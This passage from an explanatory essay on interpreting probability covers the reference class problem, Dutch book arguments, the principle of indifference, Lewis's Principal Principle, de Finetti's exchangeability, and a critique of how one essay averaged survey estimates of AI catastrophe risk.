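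Tetlock still thought such classes were useful, and he may well be right, since a forecaster who knows how often countries leave international agreements knows more than one who doesn't. According to the essay that quotes him, no choice of class is clearly correct, even in car insurance, but using a different set of past drivers might change an estimate by only about 20%, for example from 5% to 6%. An insurer can tolerate that difference. Frequencies provide much weaker guidance when reasonable classes give figures as far apart as 5% and 60%.

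An insurer makes thousands of predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once lets statistical tools efficiently minimise the reference class problem across all of them, although they can't solve it for an individual. An insurer can check whether its predictions are accurate for groups such as smokers and new drivers, but two methods might pass all these checks and still give different predictions for John Smith.

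### The problem isn't only for frequentists

Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability have a reference class problem, just as frequentism does. If a probability is the share of equally possible cases, someone has to choose how to divide up the cases. If it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, someone has to choose which evidence to include. If it is a propensity, then John Smith's propensity to reach 61 depends on which features of him and his surroundings make up the set-up. If it is a credence that should follow the known frequencies, John Smith still needs to know which frequency to follow.

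Some versions of these accounts avoid the problem, such as one on which any credence is acceptable as long as it fits the person's other credences. But Hájek calls such versions "no-theory theories", because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that just reinterpreting an individual's probability as a credence doesn't solve the problem, because we still have to work out which objective facts should constrain that credence.

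Hájek separates two questions. The metaphysical one is whether there is such a thing as *the* probability that John Smith will live to 61. The epistemological one is which of the many available figures Smith should rely on when he decides, say, whether to buy an annuity.

Hájek's answer to the metaphysical question is that all probability is conditional. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given",

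P(lives to 61 | Englishman of 50) = 85%

P(lives to 61 | person of 50 with tuberculosis) = 40%

A man's probability of survival can differ relative to different conditions without contradiction, just as York can be both north of London and south of Edinburgh. A mistake arises only if we drop the condition and ask for the probability of his survival in itself. Reichenbach had earlier made a similar point about frequencies. In his notation, a probability always relates an outcome to a reference class, and a statement that doesn't mention the class is shorthand for one that does.

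If Hájek is right, nothing has a probability in itself, whether it happens once or many times, so the original argument loses its force. He concedes that the epistemological question remains, since John Smith still needs one figure to act on.

This question hardly arises for radium because, as far as anyone can tell, no further fact about an undecayed atom would change its 50% chance. But almost any new fact about John Smith's health could change the figure for him.

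### From "no probability" to "no known chance"

A better argument is about what people can know:

1. Before an event happens, someone can know its chance only from frequencies in similar cases or from a well-tested theory.
2. Some one-off events have no sufficiently similar cases and no well-tested theory that covers them.
3. So nobody knows the chances of those events in advance.

This version allows the lone atom to have a known chance, since a well-tested theory covers it. A newly made die seems to be an exception to the first premise. Before anyone has thrown it, we can be confident that each face has a chance of about 1/6, seemingly just because we have no reason to favour any face. Reichenbach replied that we also know that the die is symmetrical, and that experience has taught us something general about how such objects behave. If we knew only that a box contained an object with six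 labels on it, we would also have no reason to favour any label, but we would know nothing about the chances.

Engineers can also calculate the chance of an accident that has never happened by combining the chances of the failures that would cause it. If each of two pumps fails on one day in 1,000, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But this assumes that the pumps fail independently. If a flood can stop both, the true chance could be far higher, and records of each pump on its own wouldn't reveal this.

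The second premise is plausible for many political events, including Greece's possible exit from the euro. But loosely similar cases can rule out extreme figures even when they don't support a precise one, so it is often more accurate to call a chance poorly known than unknown.

### An impact that nobody has recorded

No one has ever recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can still estimate the probability of one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. They then extend that relationship to energies beyond any they have observed, and separately estimate how much energy would cause a catastrophe. The essay on AI risk contrasts this with extinction from AI, for which it finds neither a reference class nor a grounded theory.

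Suppose, for illustration, that impacts with an energy of at least 1 kiloton of TNT happen four times a year, and that impacts become eight times rarer with every tenfold increase in energy. An energy of 100 million kilotons is eight tenfold increases above 1 kiloton, so impacts of at least that size are 8⁸, or about 17 million, times rarer. They happen about once in 4.2 million years, and the probability of one in a given century is about 1 in 42,000.

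| How much rarer impacts become per tenfold increase in energy | Average time between impacts of at least 100 million kilotons | Probability in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 1.4 million years | 1 in 14,000 |
| 8 times | 4.2 million years | 1 in 42,000 |
| 9 times | 10.8 million years | 1 in 108,000 |

Changing the factor from 8 to 7 triples the answer, so counts of small impacts aren't enough by themselves. Other evidence makes the extrapolation believable. Astronomers can count large asteroids through telescopes and large craters on the Moon, and a theory of how asteroids break up in collisions predicts roughly this kind of relationship between size and number. The estimate of how much energy would cause a catastrophe is less secure, because it depends on harvests and governments as well as physics.

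The figure of 1 in 42,000 is well founded, but it probably isn't the physical chance of an impact in the coming century. Large asteroids have such regular orbits that whether one will hit us in that time is already largely settled, much as the top card of a shuffled pack is fixed before anyone turns it over. If astronomers had found 90% of the asteroids of that size and ruled out an impact by any of them, the probability would fall to about 1 in 420,000, even though no asteroid had changed course.

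### Which version survives

The original argument fails. The lone atom is a strong counterexample to its first premise, and its second premise is either false or would also rule out probabilities for coin tosses. The argument about evidence holds, but it shows only that nobody knows the chance of the event, not that the event has no probability.

The two claims also have different implications for research. In 1750 many scholars doubted that stones fell from the sky, and nobody could have given a well-founded probability for a large asteroid impact, although large asteroids were about as common then as they are now. Someone who concluded that such an impact had no probability would have had no reason to look for one, while someone who thought the probability was unknown would have had good reason to start counting meteorites and craters.

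Nor does the surviving argument rule out credences about events whose chances nobody knows, such as a forecaster's 30% for Greece in 2015.

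## Probability as degree of belief

The forecaster's 30% for Greece was a credence, which nobody can measure by counting. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed measuring a credence by the price at which a person would bet.

### A price for a belief

A ticket pays $1 if Greece leaves the euro in 2015 and nothing if it doesn't. Your credence that Greece will leave is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 30 cents, your credence is 30%. You have to name the price before you know whether you will be buying or selling. If you think the ticket is worth 30 cents but name 50, you might have to overpay for it, and if you name 10, you might have to sell it for too little.

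This gives the 30% a definite meaning without a series of similar events, since one ticket is enough. The event need not lie in the future. *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* quotes a preface in which de Finetti says the uncertainty may concern a forgotten past, or even a calculation that we can't be bothered to do. A historian can price a ticket on whether the general's letter is a forgery, and a schoolchild one on whether the thousandth decimal of pi is a 7.

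Betting prices are an imperfect measure of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a football coach who bets heavily on his own team to show support, and a person who bets so much on a good night's sleep that the bet keeps her awake. It also mentions a man in Britain who placed a bet at the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. A bet that pays out if humanity goes extinct is worth almost nothing even to someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain, because nobody would be left to collect. For such an event, it makes more sense to ask the forecaster whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 10 of the 100 balls are red.

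Money is also an unreliable measure of value, since a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramsey therefore worked from preferences. He first looked for a claim that a person doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely as not. She considers such a claim as likely as not if, for two prizes that she values differently, she doesn't mind which one she gets if the claim is true and which she gets if it is false. Ramsey then used gambles on that claim to build a scale for how much she values other things. Suppose that on this scale she values a day at the beach at 10, a day at the museum at 7 and a day at home at 0. If she is indifferent between going to the museum and a plan to go to the beach if it is sunny and stay home if it isn't, her credence in sunshine is (7 − 0)/(10 − 0), or 70%.

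### A bet that cannot be won

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and also 0.6 in its denial. If she bets according to her credences, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and 60 cents for another that pays $1 if it is false.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the two tickets | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Payment from the ticket on the claim | $1.00 | $0 |
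| Payment from the ticket on the denial | $0 | $1.00 |
| Result | Loses $0.20 | Loses $0.20 |

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that the person finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee her a loss. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4 instead, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for a total of 80 cents and collect $1.

The same trick works against someone who breaks the addition rule. Suppose a forecaster gives Greece a 10% probability of leaving in the first half of the year, 20% in the second half and 25% in the year as a whole. A bookmaker sells her tickets on the two halves for a total of 30 cents and buys a ticket on the whole year from her for 25 cents. She loses 5 cents whether or not Greece leaves, because if it does, she wins $1 on one ticket and owes $1 on another, and if it doesn't, none of the tickets pays out.

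People whose credences obey the rules of probability are *coherent*. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved in 1955 that if your betting prices are coherent in this way, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee you a loss.

### Why should a betting loss make a belief irrational?

The *Dutch book argument* uses these results to support a conclusion about belief:

1. Someone with a credence of p in a claim should regard p dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
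2. If her credences break the rules of probability, some set of tickets at those prices guarantees her a loss. If they obey the rules, no such set exists.
3. It is irrational to regard as fair a set of bets that guarantees a loss.
4. So it is irrational to have credences that break the rules of probability.

The second premise is mathematics, so critics attack the other two. The simplest objection is that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Another, due to Hájek, is the "Czech book". A foolish bookmaker might buy the two 60-cent tickets from her instead of selling them, and she would then be certain to gain 20 cents. If a possible sure loss counts against incoherence, a possible sure gain seems to count in its favour. Hájek answers that reasonable people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent person with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would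 buy both tickets at 40 cents each and gain 20 cents for certain. So anyone can have a sure gain, but only incoherent people are exposed to sure losses.

Ramsey's remarks suggest a better answer to the person who never bets, which is that incoherence is a fault whether or not a bookmaker exploits it. He complained that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how someone presented the options to her. She would see that the two tickets are worth exactly $1 as a pair, yet she values them separately at a total of $1.20.

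This answer assumes that the value of two bets is the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might rationally accept either of two $2 bets but not both. Measuring the stakes by how much he values them, instead of in dollars, helps only if those values can be added.

The rules also require certainty about every truth of logic and, on many versions, every truth of mathematics. A mathematician in 1980 might reasonably have been 80% confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. By the Dutch book standard, she was open to a sure loss because the theorem was true. But no bookmaker in 1980 knew that, and it would have been odd to call her more rational for being certain without a proof. In such cases, coherence is an ideal that perhaps nobody should try very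 hard to reach.

A subtler problem, which the philosopher Brian Hedden has pointed out, concerns the first premise. The woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 could work out what a 60-cent ticket is worth to her. She stands to gain 40 cents if the claim is true and lose 60 cents if it is false, and her credence in each is 0.6:

0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents

So by her own credences, the ticket is a bad buy at 60 cents. She would break even at 50 cents, and at that price the two tickets together cost $1 and return $1. 60 cents is the fair price only if we multiply the loss by 0.4 instead of 0.6, which assumes part of what the argument was supposed to prove, that her credence in the denial *ought* to be 0.4.

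Some philosophers have tried to argue that credences should follow the probability rules without relying on betting. David Christensen argues that credences that break the rules are defective because they would justify unfair bets in a simple agent who cares only about money. An objection in the encyclopedia is that the defect then lies in the agent's credences and preferences together, so it may not carry over to people who want other things. James Joyce argues instead that anyone whose credences break the rules could have others that are closer to the truth however things turn out.

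The Dutch book argument is most persuasive when applied to credences that people use to make decisions. A minister who uses one forecast to decide on spending and an incompatible forecast to decide on regulation can waste money whatever the outcome. The argument is less persuasive when applied to someone who holds opinions but never acts on them.

### Coherent people can disagree about almost anything

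Suppose Ann's credence that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is 1%, and Bob's is 90%. If Ann gives 99% to the claim that it won't and Bob gives 10%, both are coherent, and nobody can make a Dutch book against either of them. A trader could buy a ticket that pays $1 if AI causes extinction by then from Ann for 1 cent and sell it to Bob for 90 cents, but that exploits their disagreement and doesn't show that either is irrational.

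Coherence is a limited test of credences, roughly as consistency is of a witness's statements. A story that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, but a consistent story can still be entirely false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a coherent person could even be certain that a particular English sentence rules the universe. Some philosophers also require that only logical falsehoods get a credence of 0, which forbids certainty in this claim but still allows a credence of 99.9%.

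Most subjectivists also accept a rule for learning called *conditioning*. When you become certain of some evidence, your new credence in a claim should equal your old credence in the claim given that evidence. Following this rule keeps Ann and Bob each consistent over time, but they can still disagree about what the evidence means, because their old credences given that evidence can differ.

Ramsey saw that reasonable belief requires more than coherence. He imagined someone who concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever it is yellow, and asked what credence it would be best for that person to have in this conclusion. He answered that it should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Frequency is thus a standard for judging credences, though it no longer defines them. Applying this standard to a one-off event raises the reference class problem again.

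### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Many people think at least one credence is rationally required: someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question should give 50% to each answer. This is a case of the *principle of indifference*, which says that possibilities should have the same probability if you have no evidence favouring one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes coined the name, but Laplace had already used the idea. The principle works well when a prize is behind one of three identical doors, where nearly everyone would give each door 1/3.

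But the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. In an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and you know nothing else about them. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot?

| What you treat as equally spread | The same cubes described in that way | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a side, from 0 to 1 foot | Up to 1/2 foot | 1/2 |
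| Area of a face, from 0 to 1 square foot | Up to 1/4 square foot | 1/4 |
| Volume, from 0 to 1 cubic foot | Up to 1/8 cubic foot | 1/8 |

Each row describes exactly the same cubes, and your ignorance doesn't favour any row.

The problem also affects yes-or-no questions. If ignorance means assigning 50%, someone who knows nothing about space travel should give 50% to a Mars landing before 2050 and 50% to one before 2100. She must then give 0% to a first landing between 2050 and 2100, even though she knows nothing that would rule it out.

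The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to repair the principle of indifference by requiring the same answer for every equivalent restatement of a problem. Sometimes only one answer passes this test, but sometimes the problem is too vague to settle which restatements are equivalent. Even careful reasoning about symmetry can lead us to treat the wrong cases as equally likely. If we track each particle separately, there are four ways to place two particles in two boxes, and treating these as equally likely gives a probability of 1/4 that both are in the left box. If we count only how many particles are in each box, there are three cases, and the probability is 1/3. Photons distributed among quantum states follow the second pattern, which physicists had to learn from experiments.

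In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the 50% rule but argues that it hardly ever applies. He writes that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that if this sounds absurd, it is because we all know a good deal. We know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, which suggests a low figure, but also that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so we can't treat it as an average technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly doubts that a total lack of evidence ever arises outside artificial examples.

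Alexander is right that nobody is in the state of total ignorance to which the principle of indifference applies. This answers critics who think a credence about AI has to start from 50%, but it doesn't rescue the principle. Anyone who understands a question about 2050 and 2100 knows that 2050 comes first, so a defender can't save the principle by limiting it to people who don't know that. Once we admit that people know things, we have to decide how much each thing matters, and the principle doesn't help with that. Other critics would rather represent deep ignorance by a range of probabilities than by a single number.

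### The Principal Principle

A known chance constrains credence far more tightly. If you are certain that a coin about to be tossed has a 50% chance of landing heads, and you know nothing else that matters, your credence in heads should be 50%. Lewis generalised this into what he called the *Principal Principle*:

Cr(A | chance of A = x, and admissible evidence) = x

Cr(A | ...) means a reasonable person's credence in A given what follows the bar. Let A be the claim that a particular radium atom will decay within 1,600 years. If you know that the chance of A is 50%, your credence in A should be 50%. If you also know that the chance of the atom decaying within a year is 0.043%, your credence that it will do so should be 0.043%.

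Once a person is certain of an event's chance, most other information should make no difference to her credence that it will happen. Lewis imagines someone who is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, even though it has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses and similar coins have landed heads in about 90% of thousands of tosses. Such evidence would normally make a person doubt that the chance is 50%. But if she remains certain, her credence in heads on the next toss should stay at 50%, because the earlier tosses are *admissible* evidence, meaning that they bear on the next toss only as evidence about the chance.

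Inadmissible evidence bears on the outcome more directly. Suppose an unstable atom had a 50% chance at noon of decaying by one o'clock. At one, a technician who reads the detector correctly nine times out of ten tells you that it decayed. You still believe the chance at noon was 50%, but your credence that the atom decayed should now be 90%.

Lewis suggested that, as a rule, information about the past up to a given moment is admissible at that moment, and so are theories about how chances depend on the past. Information about *later* chances may be inadmissible. If you learn at eleven o'clock that the walker's chance of reaching the centre of the labyrinth will have fallen to 26% by half past, you have learned something about the coin tosses in between. Lewis gave no general definition of admissibility, and Meacham (2005) complains in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* that there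 is still no agreement on what counts as admissible. This rarely causes difficulty with radium, since nobody receives news of decays before they happen.

The principle matters for one-off events because it applies directly to single cases. Reichenbach had to treat a probability for one throw of a die as a fiction derived from a series of throws. On Lewis's view, the chance belongs to a particular atom at a particular time, so a person can adopt it as her credence about that atom without choosing a reference class, even if the atom is the only one of its kind.

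Lewis didn't derive the Principal Principle from anything more basic. He thought it captured everything we know about chance, and he asked philosophers to reject any theory of chance that conflicted with it. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) lists it among the rules that have their own Dutch book argument. Betting might help justify the principle. Someone who knows that the chance of heads is 50% but has a credence of 60% will pay 60 cents for each ticket that pays $1 on heads. Over thousands of tosses, she has an overwhelming chance of losing about 10 cents per ticket. But unlike the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, she isn't certain to lose, and we need the Principal Principle itself to get from "she has a high chance of losing" to "she should expect to lose".

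Philosophers also disagree about whether the principle fits the subjective view. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) argue that when chances inform credences, the subjective theory fails to support ordinary standards of what is reasonable. They trace the problem to a tension between the principle and the usual treatment of conditional credences as conditional probabilities.

When nobody knows the chance, the principle constrains your credence much less. Your credence should still be an average of the possible chances, as in the bent coin example, where it was 62%, but the weights in that average are your own credences. Ann may think the chance of extinction is probably tiny and Bob that it is probably large, and both can obey the principle.

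### De Finetti's way of doing without chance

De Finetti didn't believe in physical chances, so he had to explain what people mean when they say they don't know a bent coin's chance of heads. He worked out his explanation around 1930 and built it into his theory in *La prévision* (1937). It starts from the idea of exchangeability. Trials are *exchangeable* for a person if their order makes no difference to her credences about them. If three tosses are exchangeable for her, she must give heads-heads-tails the same credence as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

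This is weaker than treating the tosses as independent, because it lets her learn. Suppose she behaves as if the coin has either a 30% or a 70% chance of heads and considers both equally likely. Her credence in heads on the first toss is 50%. Her credence in two heads is

0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29

So after one head, her credence in another is 0.29/0.5, or 58%. Her credence in heads followed by tails is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and her credence in tails followed by heads is the same, so the tosses are exchangeable.

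De Finetti's *representation theorem* is that every case works like this one. If a person regards the trials as exchangeable, however long the series might continue, then her credences are exactly those of someone who believes in a fixed but unknown chance x. For any particular series with h heads and t tails,

P(series) = ∫₀¹ xʰ (1 − x)ᵗ w(x) dx

The integral is an average over all values of x from 0 to 1, with each value weighted by w(x). With only two possible values, it reduces to the sum above. For someone who believes in chance, w(x) expresses her credences about the chance, and the formula follows from the Principal Principle and the independence of the tosses. For de Finetti, w(x) only summarises her credences about series of heads and tails, and no chance need exist. Both views give the same probabilities. According to Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works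 of Ramsey and de Finetti*, exchangeability connected frequency with degree of belief, and only then did the subjective view become a full interpretation of probability.

The condition that the series could continue indefinitely is essential. If you draw two balls without replacement from a bag with one red ball and one black, the draws are exchangeable, since red-black and black-red are equally likely. But two reds are impossible, whereas any mixture of fixed chances that gives 50% to red on the first draw must give at least 25% to two reds.

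Exchangeability is also an opinion, and coherence doesn't require anyone to hold it. It would be a poor opinion about the throws of a darts player who improves with practice.

### Three heads in a row

Laplace's *rule of succession* is what the formula gives when every value of x has the same weight, so that w(x) = 1. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads three times in three tosses. The credence in three heads was

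∫₀¹ x³ dx = 1/4

and the credence in four heads was

∫₀¹ x⁴ dx = 1/5

So the credence in a fourth head, given the first three, is (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5. In general, after N successes in N trials, the rule gives the next success a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2).

The equal weights again come from applying the principle of indifference, this time to chances, and they depend on how the chances are described. If you give equal weight to every value of x² instead, the credence in a fourth head becomes 5/6. The difference is small, though, and shrinks with every toss.

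The larger danger is applying the rule of succession to trials that aren't exchangeable. The years of a person's life aren't exchangeable because people, unlike radium atoms, age. If each year counts as a trial, the rule gives a 10-year-old a probability of 11/12, or 92%, of surviving another year, and a 100-year-old a probability of 101/102, or 99%.

Even for exchangeable trials, Laplace's rule is one choice among many. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap replaced it with a family of rules that differ in a number λ, which measures how slowly a person learns. For a die, the credence in a six on the next roll is (number of sixes + λ/6)/(number of rolls + λ). After 10 sixes in 20 rolls, someone with λ = 6 has a credence of 42% in another six, while someone with λ = 60 has a credence of 25%. Carnap had hoped to make probability a branch of logic, but critics object that no particular value of λ follows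 from logic.

### Long series bring opinions together

Fortunately, the starting point matters less and less as trials accumulate. Suppose Ann and Bob turn from AI to a bent coin, and Ann begins with a credence of 1% in heads and Bob with 90%. Both regard the tosses as exchangeable, and each gives the starting opinion as much weight as ten tosses. The credence in heads on the next toss is then (heads so far + 10 × starting credence)/(tosses so far + 10). If 60% of the tosses land heads, their credences change as follows:

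| Tosses so far | Heads | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 6 | 30.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 60 | 54.6% | 62.7% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 59.9% | 60.0% |

After a thousand tosses, it hardly matters whose initial estimate was closer. Subjectivists can therefore explain why physicists agree about radium without saying that the physicists began with the same opinions. But convergence does require some shared assumptions. If Ann were certain from the start that the coin was fair, no number of tosses would move her from 50%. And if Bob suspected that someone was secretly swapping the coin, the tosses would no longer be exchangeable for him, and he might draw quite different conclusions from them.

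A one-off event doesn't provide a series like this, but Ann and Bob can still learn about whether AI will cause extinction. Ann's 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and Bob's 90% is odds of 9 to 1. If they find evidence that both consider ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't, conditioning on it multiplies each person's odds by ten. Ann moves to 10 to 99, or about 9%, and Bob moves to 90 to 1, or about 99%, so both learn from the evidence without getting closer to agreement.

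Much stronger evidence would bring Ann and Bob close to agreement. If the evidence were 10,000 times as likely given extinction as given survival, Ann's probability of extinction would be 99% too. Each coin toss is weak evidence, but thousands of them add up to evidence that strong, and treating the tosses as exchangeable determines how much each one counts. For a one-off event, Ann and Bob have to agree separately on how strong each piece of evidence is, and people who disagree about the event often disagree about that too.

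People who disagree about the probability of a one-off case can sometimes settle the disagreement by using the record of many similar cases. Two historians might start at 1% and 90% on whether a general's letter is genuine. If a laboratory has tested the ink on thousands of documents of known date, it can say how often its test mistakes a genuine letter for a forgery, and the historians may end up agreeing. No test with a comparable record exists for whether an advanced AI system will cause human extinction.

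## When equal probabilities rest on unequal knowledge

People can also agree on a probability while knowing very different amounts. Suppose Ann has a coin that she knows is fair. Bob has a trick coin with the same face on both sides, and he considers it equally likely that the face is heads or tails. Ann and Bob each give heads on the next toss a probability of 50%, and each would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. They differ as soon as there is more than one toss:

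| | Ann's fair coin | Bob's trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 50% | 50% |
| Heads on two tosses running | 25% | 50% |
| Heads on the next toss, after one head | 50% | 100% |
| Expected heads in 100 tosses | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 50 |

Bob will get either 100 heads or none, so he is certain to be 50 away from the number he expects.

### When the spread of possible chances matters

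As with Lewis's bent coin, a person's credence in heads should be the weighted average of the coin's possible chances. This average, m, is 50% for both Ann and Bob. Two people with the same m must give heads on a single toss the same probability, however widely their possible chances are spread.

For two heads in a row, we need the average of x², where x is the coin's chance of heads. If v is the variance of the possible chances (their average squared distance from m), the average of x² is m² + v. This gives three results for tosses that are independent once the coin's chance is fixed:

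P(two heads) = m² + v

P(heads after one head) = (m² + v)/m = m + v/m

Variance of the number of heads in n tosses = nm(1 − m) + n(n − 1)v

For the fair coin, v is 0. For the trick coin it is 0.25, because both possible chances are 0.5 away from the average. The trick coin's variance over 100 tosses is then 25 + 2,475 = 2,500, so its standard deviation is 50.

Across n similar cases, the variance from chance grows in proportion to n, but the variance from ignorance grows roughly with n². Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 bridges of the same design. If each has a known 1% chance of needing major repairs this year, the insurer expects 10 claims, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the design is instead equally likely to be sound, with a 0% chance of repairs for each bridge, or flawed, with a 2% chance, the insurer still expects 10 claims, but the standard deviation is about 10. Insuring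 more of these bridges would reduce the uncertainty from chance relative to the expected number of claims, but not the uncertainty from ignorance, because either every bridge has the flaw or none does.

The spread also determines what information is worth. Suppose a bet wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails, so its expected value is zero for both Ann and Bob. Seeing a practice toss first is worth nothing to Ann. It is worth $5 to Bob, because he can choose to bet only if the toss lands heads. That happens half the time, and he is then certain to win $10.

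A one-off event can't be tried out beforehand, but there may be other ways to learn about it. If a 10% risk is the average of two possible values, 0% and 20%, and a laboratory could find out which is correct, the research may be well worth paying for. But the spread between the two values doesn't change the odds at which someone should bet today.

### How engineers and machine-learning researchers separate the two

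Engineers often separate ignorance from chance by running one simulation inside another. To study a flood wall, they might pick a value for an unknown, such as the average flood height, and then simulate thousands of years of random floods using that value. They repeat this with other values, and the differences between the resulting failure rates represent epistemic uncertainty. Some engineers don't trust any weighting of the unknown values and report only the lowest and highest failure rates.

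Machine-learning researchers often train several models on the same task and compare their predictions. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction by its *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits at 0% or 100%. The usual split is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Some researchers treat the average entropy of several models' predictions as aleatory uncertainty and the disagreement between the models as epistemic uncertainty. If two models both predict a 50% chance of heads, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatory. If one predicts 100% and the other 0%, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. This distinction is useful when an expert has time to label only a few more images, because labels for the images on which the models disagree are likely to improve the models most.

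The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less clean in practice. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't always mean that epistemic uncertainty is low. Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues tested many methods in 2024 and found that their aleatory and epistemic estimates tended to rise and fall together, so the methods barely separated the two. Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues argued the same year that researchers use these two words for more than two quantities. In 2025 Michael Kirchhof and colleagues pointed out that common definitions contradict each other and fail for chatbots, which can reduce seemingly irreducible uncertainty by asking the user a question. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already concluded that in engineering, too, the classification depends on what the modeller can find out.

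### Averaging the risk from AI

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a philanthropic fund, tries to show that the spread of opinion about AI makes catastrophe much less likely than people think. It divides the path to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI into six steps, such as whether safe systems will be harder to build than unsafe ones, and reports how likely 42 survey respondents thought each step was. Multiplying the average estimates gives a risk of 18.7%.

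The essay then reports 5,000 simulations. Each one picks a respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplies the six answers. One low answer makes the product low, and the other answers can't offset it because none can exceed 100%. About half of the simulations therefore have a risk below 3%, while around 5% have a risk of 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, you turn each risk into odds, multiply all 5,000 odds together, take the 5,000th root and turn the result back into a probability.

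If the simulations represent worlds we might be living in, 1.6% can't be the probability of a catastrophe. The worlds with a risk of 50% or more alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, to that probability. Readers of the essay objected that the right figure for betting is the simple average. The essay loosely puts this at perhaps 15%, while one reader calculated 9.65% from its results.

A smaller example shows why the readers are right. Suppose a civilisation is equally likely to face a 0.1% or a 30% risk of disaster. Among 2,000 such civilisations, we would expect 1 disaster in the safer half and 300 in the other half, so about 15% of all the civilisations would suffer one. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of only about 2%.

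The essay defends its approach with an analogy from Scott Alexander. God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. The analogy is a good warning about averaging numbers of civilisations, but averaging probabilities works here, since the 50% probability of finding none is the simple average of 0% (if heads) and 100% (if tails).

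The geometric mean is better used to combine several people's estimates of the same probability. If three experts say 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, their geometric mean is about 1%, and there are reasonable arguments for preferring it to the simple average of 3.7%. But when a simulation takes one respondent's answer for the first step and another's for the second, the result isn't anyone's estimate.

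The simulations also treat the steps as unrelated, a weakness acknowledged in the essay. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average risk that both happen is 25% if their probabilities are unrelated, but 41% if their probabilities are always equal.

The essay's advice to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world is still sensible. It can be true both that the risk is probably below 3% and that a fair bet today would be at 10%, just as a lottery ticket will probably win nothing but still has some value.

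### Risk, uncertainty and weight

Bob knew how likely each kind of trick coin was, but often people don't know even that. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that we can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind we can't. He wanted to explain why businesses make profits. A champagne maker who knows what share of bottles will burst can treat the loss as a fixed cost, and so can every competitor, so nobody earns a profit just by bearing it. Profits go to people who take on uncertainty that nobody can price this way, such as whether customers will want a new product.

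As Ramsey and de Finetti would reply, anyone who has to name a price for a bet can put a probability on any event, but the difference in evidence that interested Knight remains. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) applies Knight's distinction to extinction from AI. He argues that any estimate is subject to uncertainty about what our options would lead to and about which possible states of the world we should consider.

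The economist John Maynard Keynes denied that every probability has a numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. He called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always increases its weight.

A person's other credences partly show the weight of evidence behind a probability, which the number alone doesn't show. By Laplace's rule of succession, a first toss that lands heads raises the credence in heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, another head raises it only from 50% to 50.5%. Some philosophers therefore identify weight with this resistance to change. But more evidence can also make a credence easier to change. Suppose you are nearly certain that a coin is fair, and then you learn that its owner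 is a magician. With this added evidence, you should be much readier to believe that the coin has two heads.

### Ellsberg's urns

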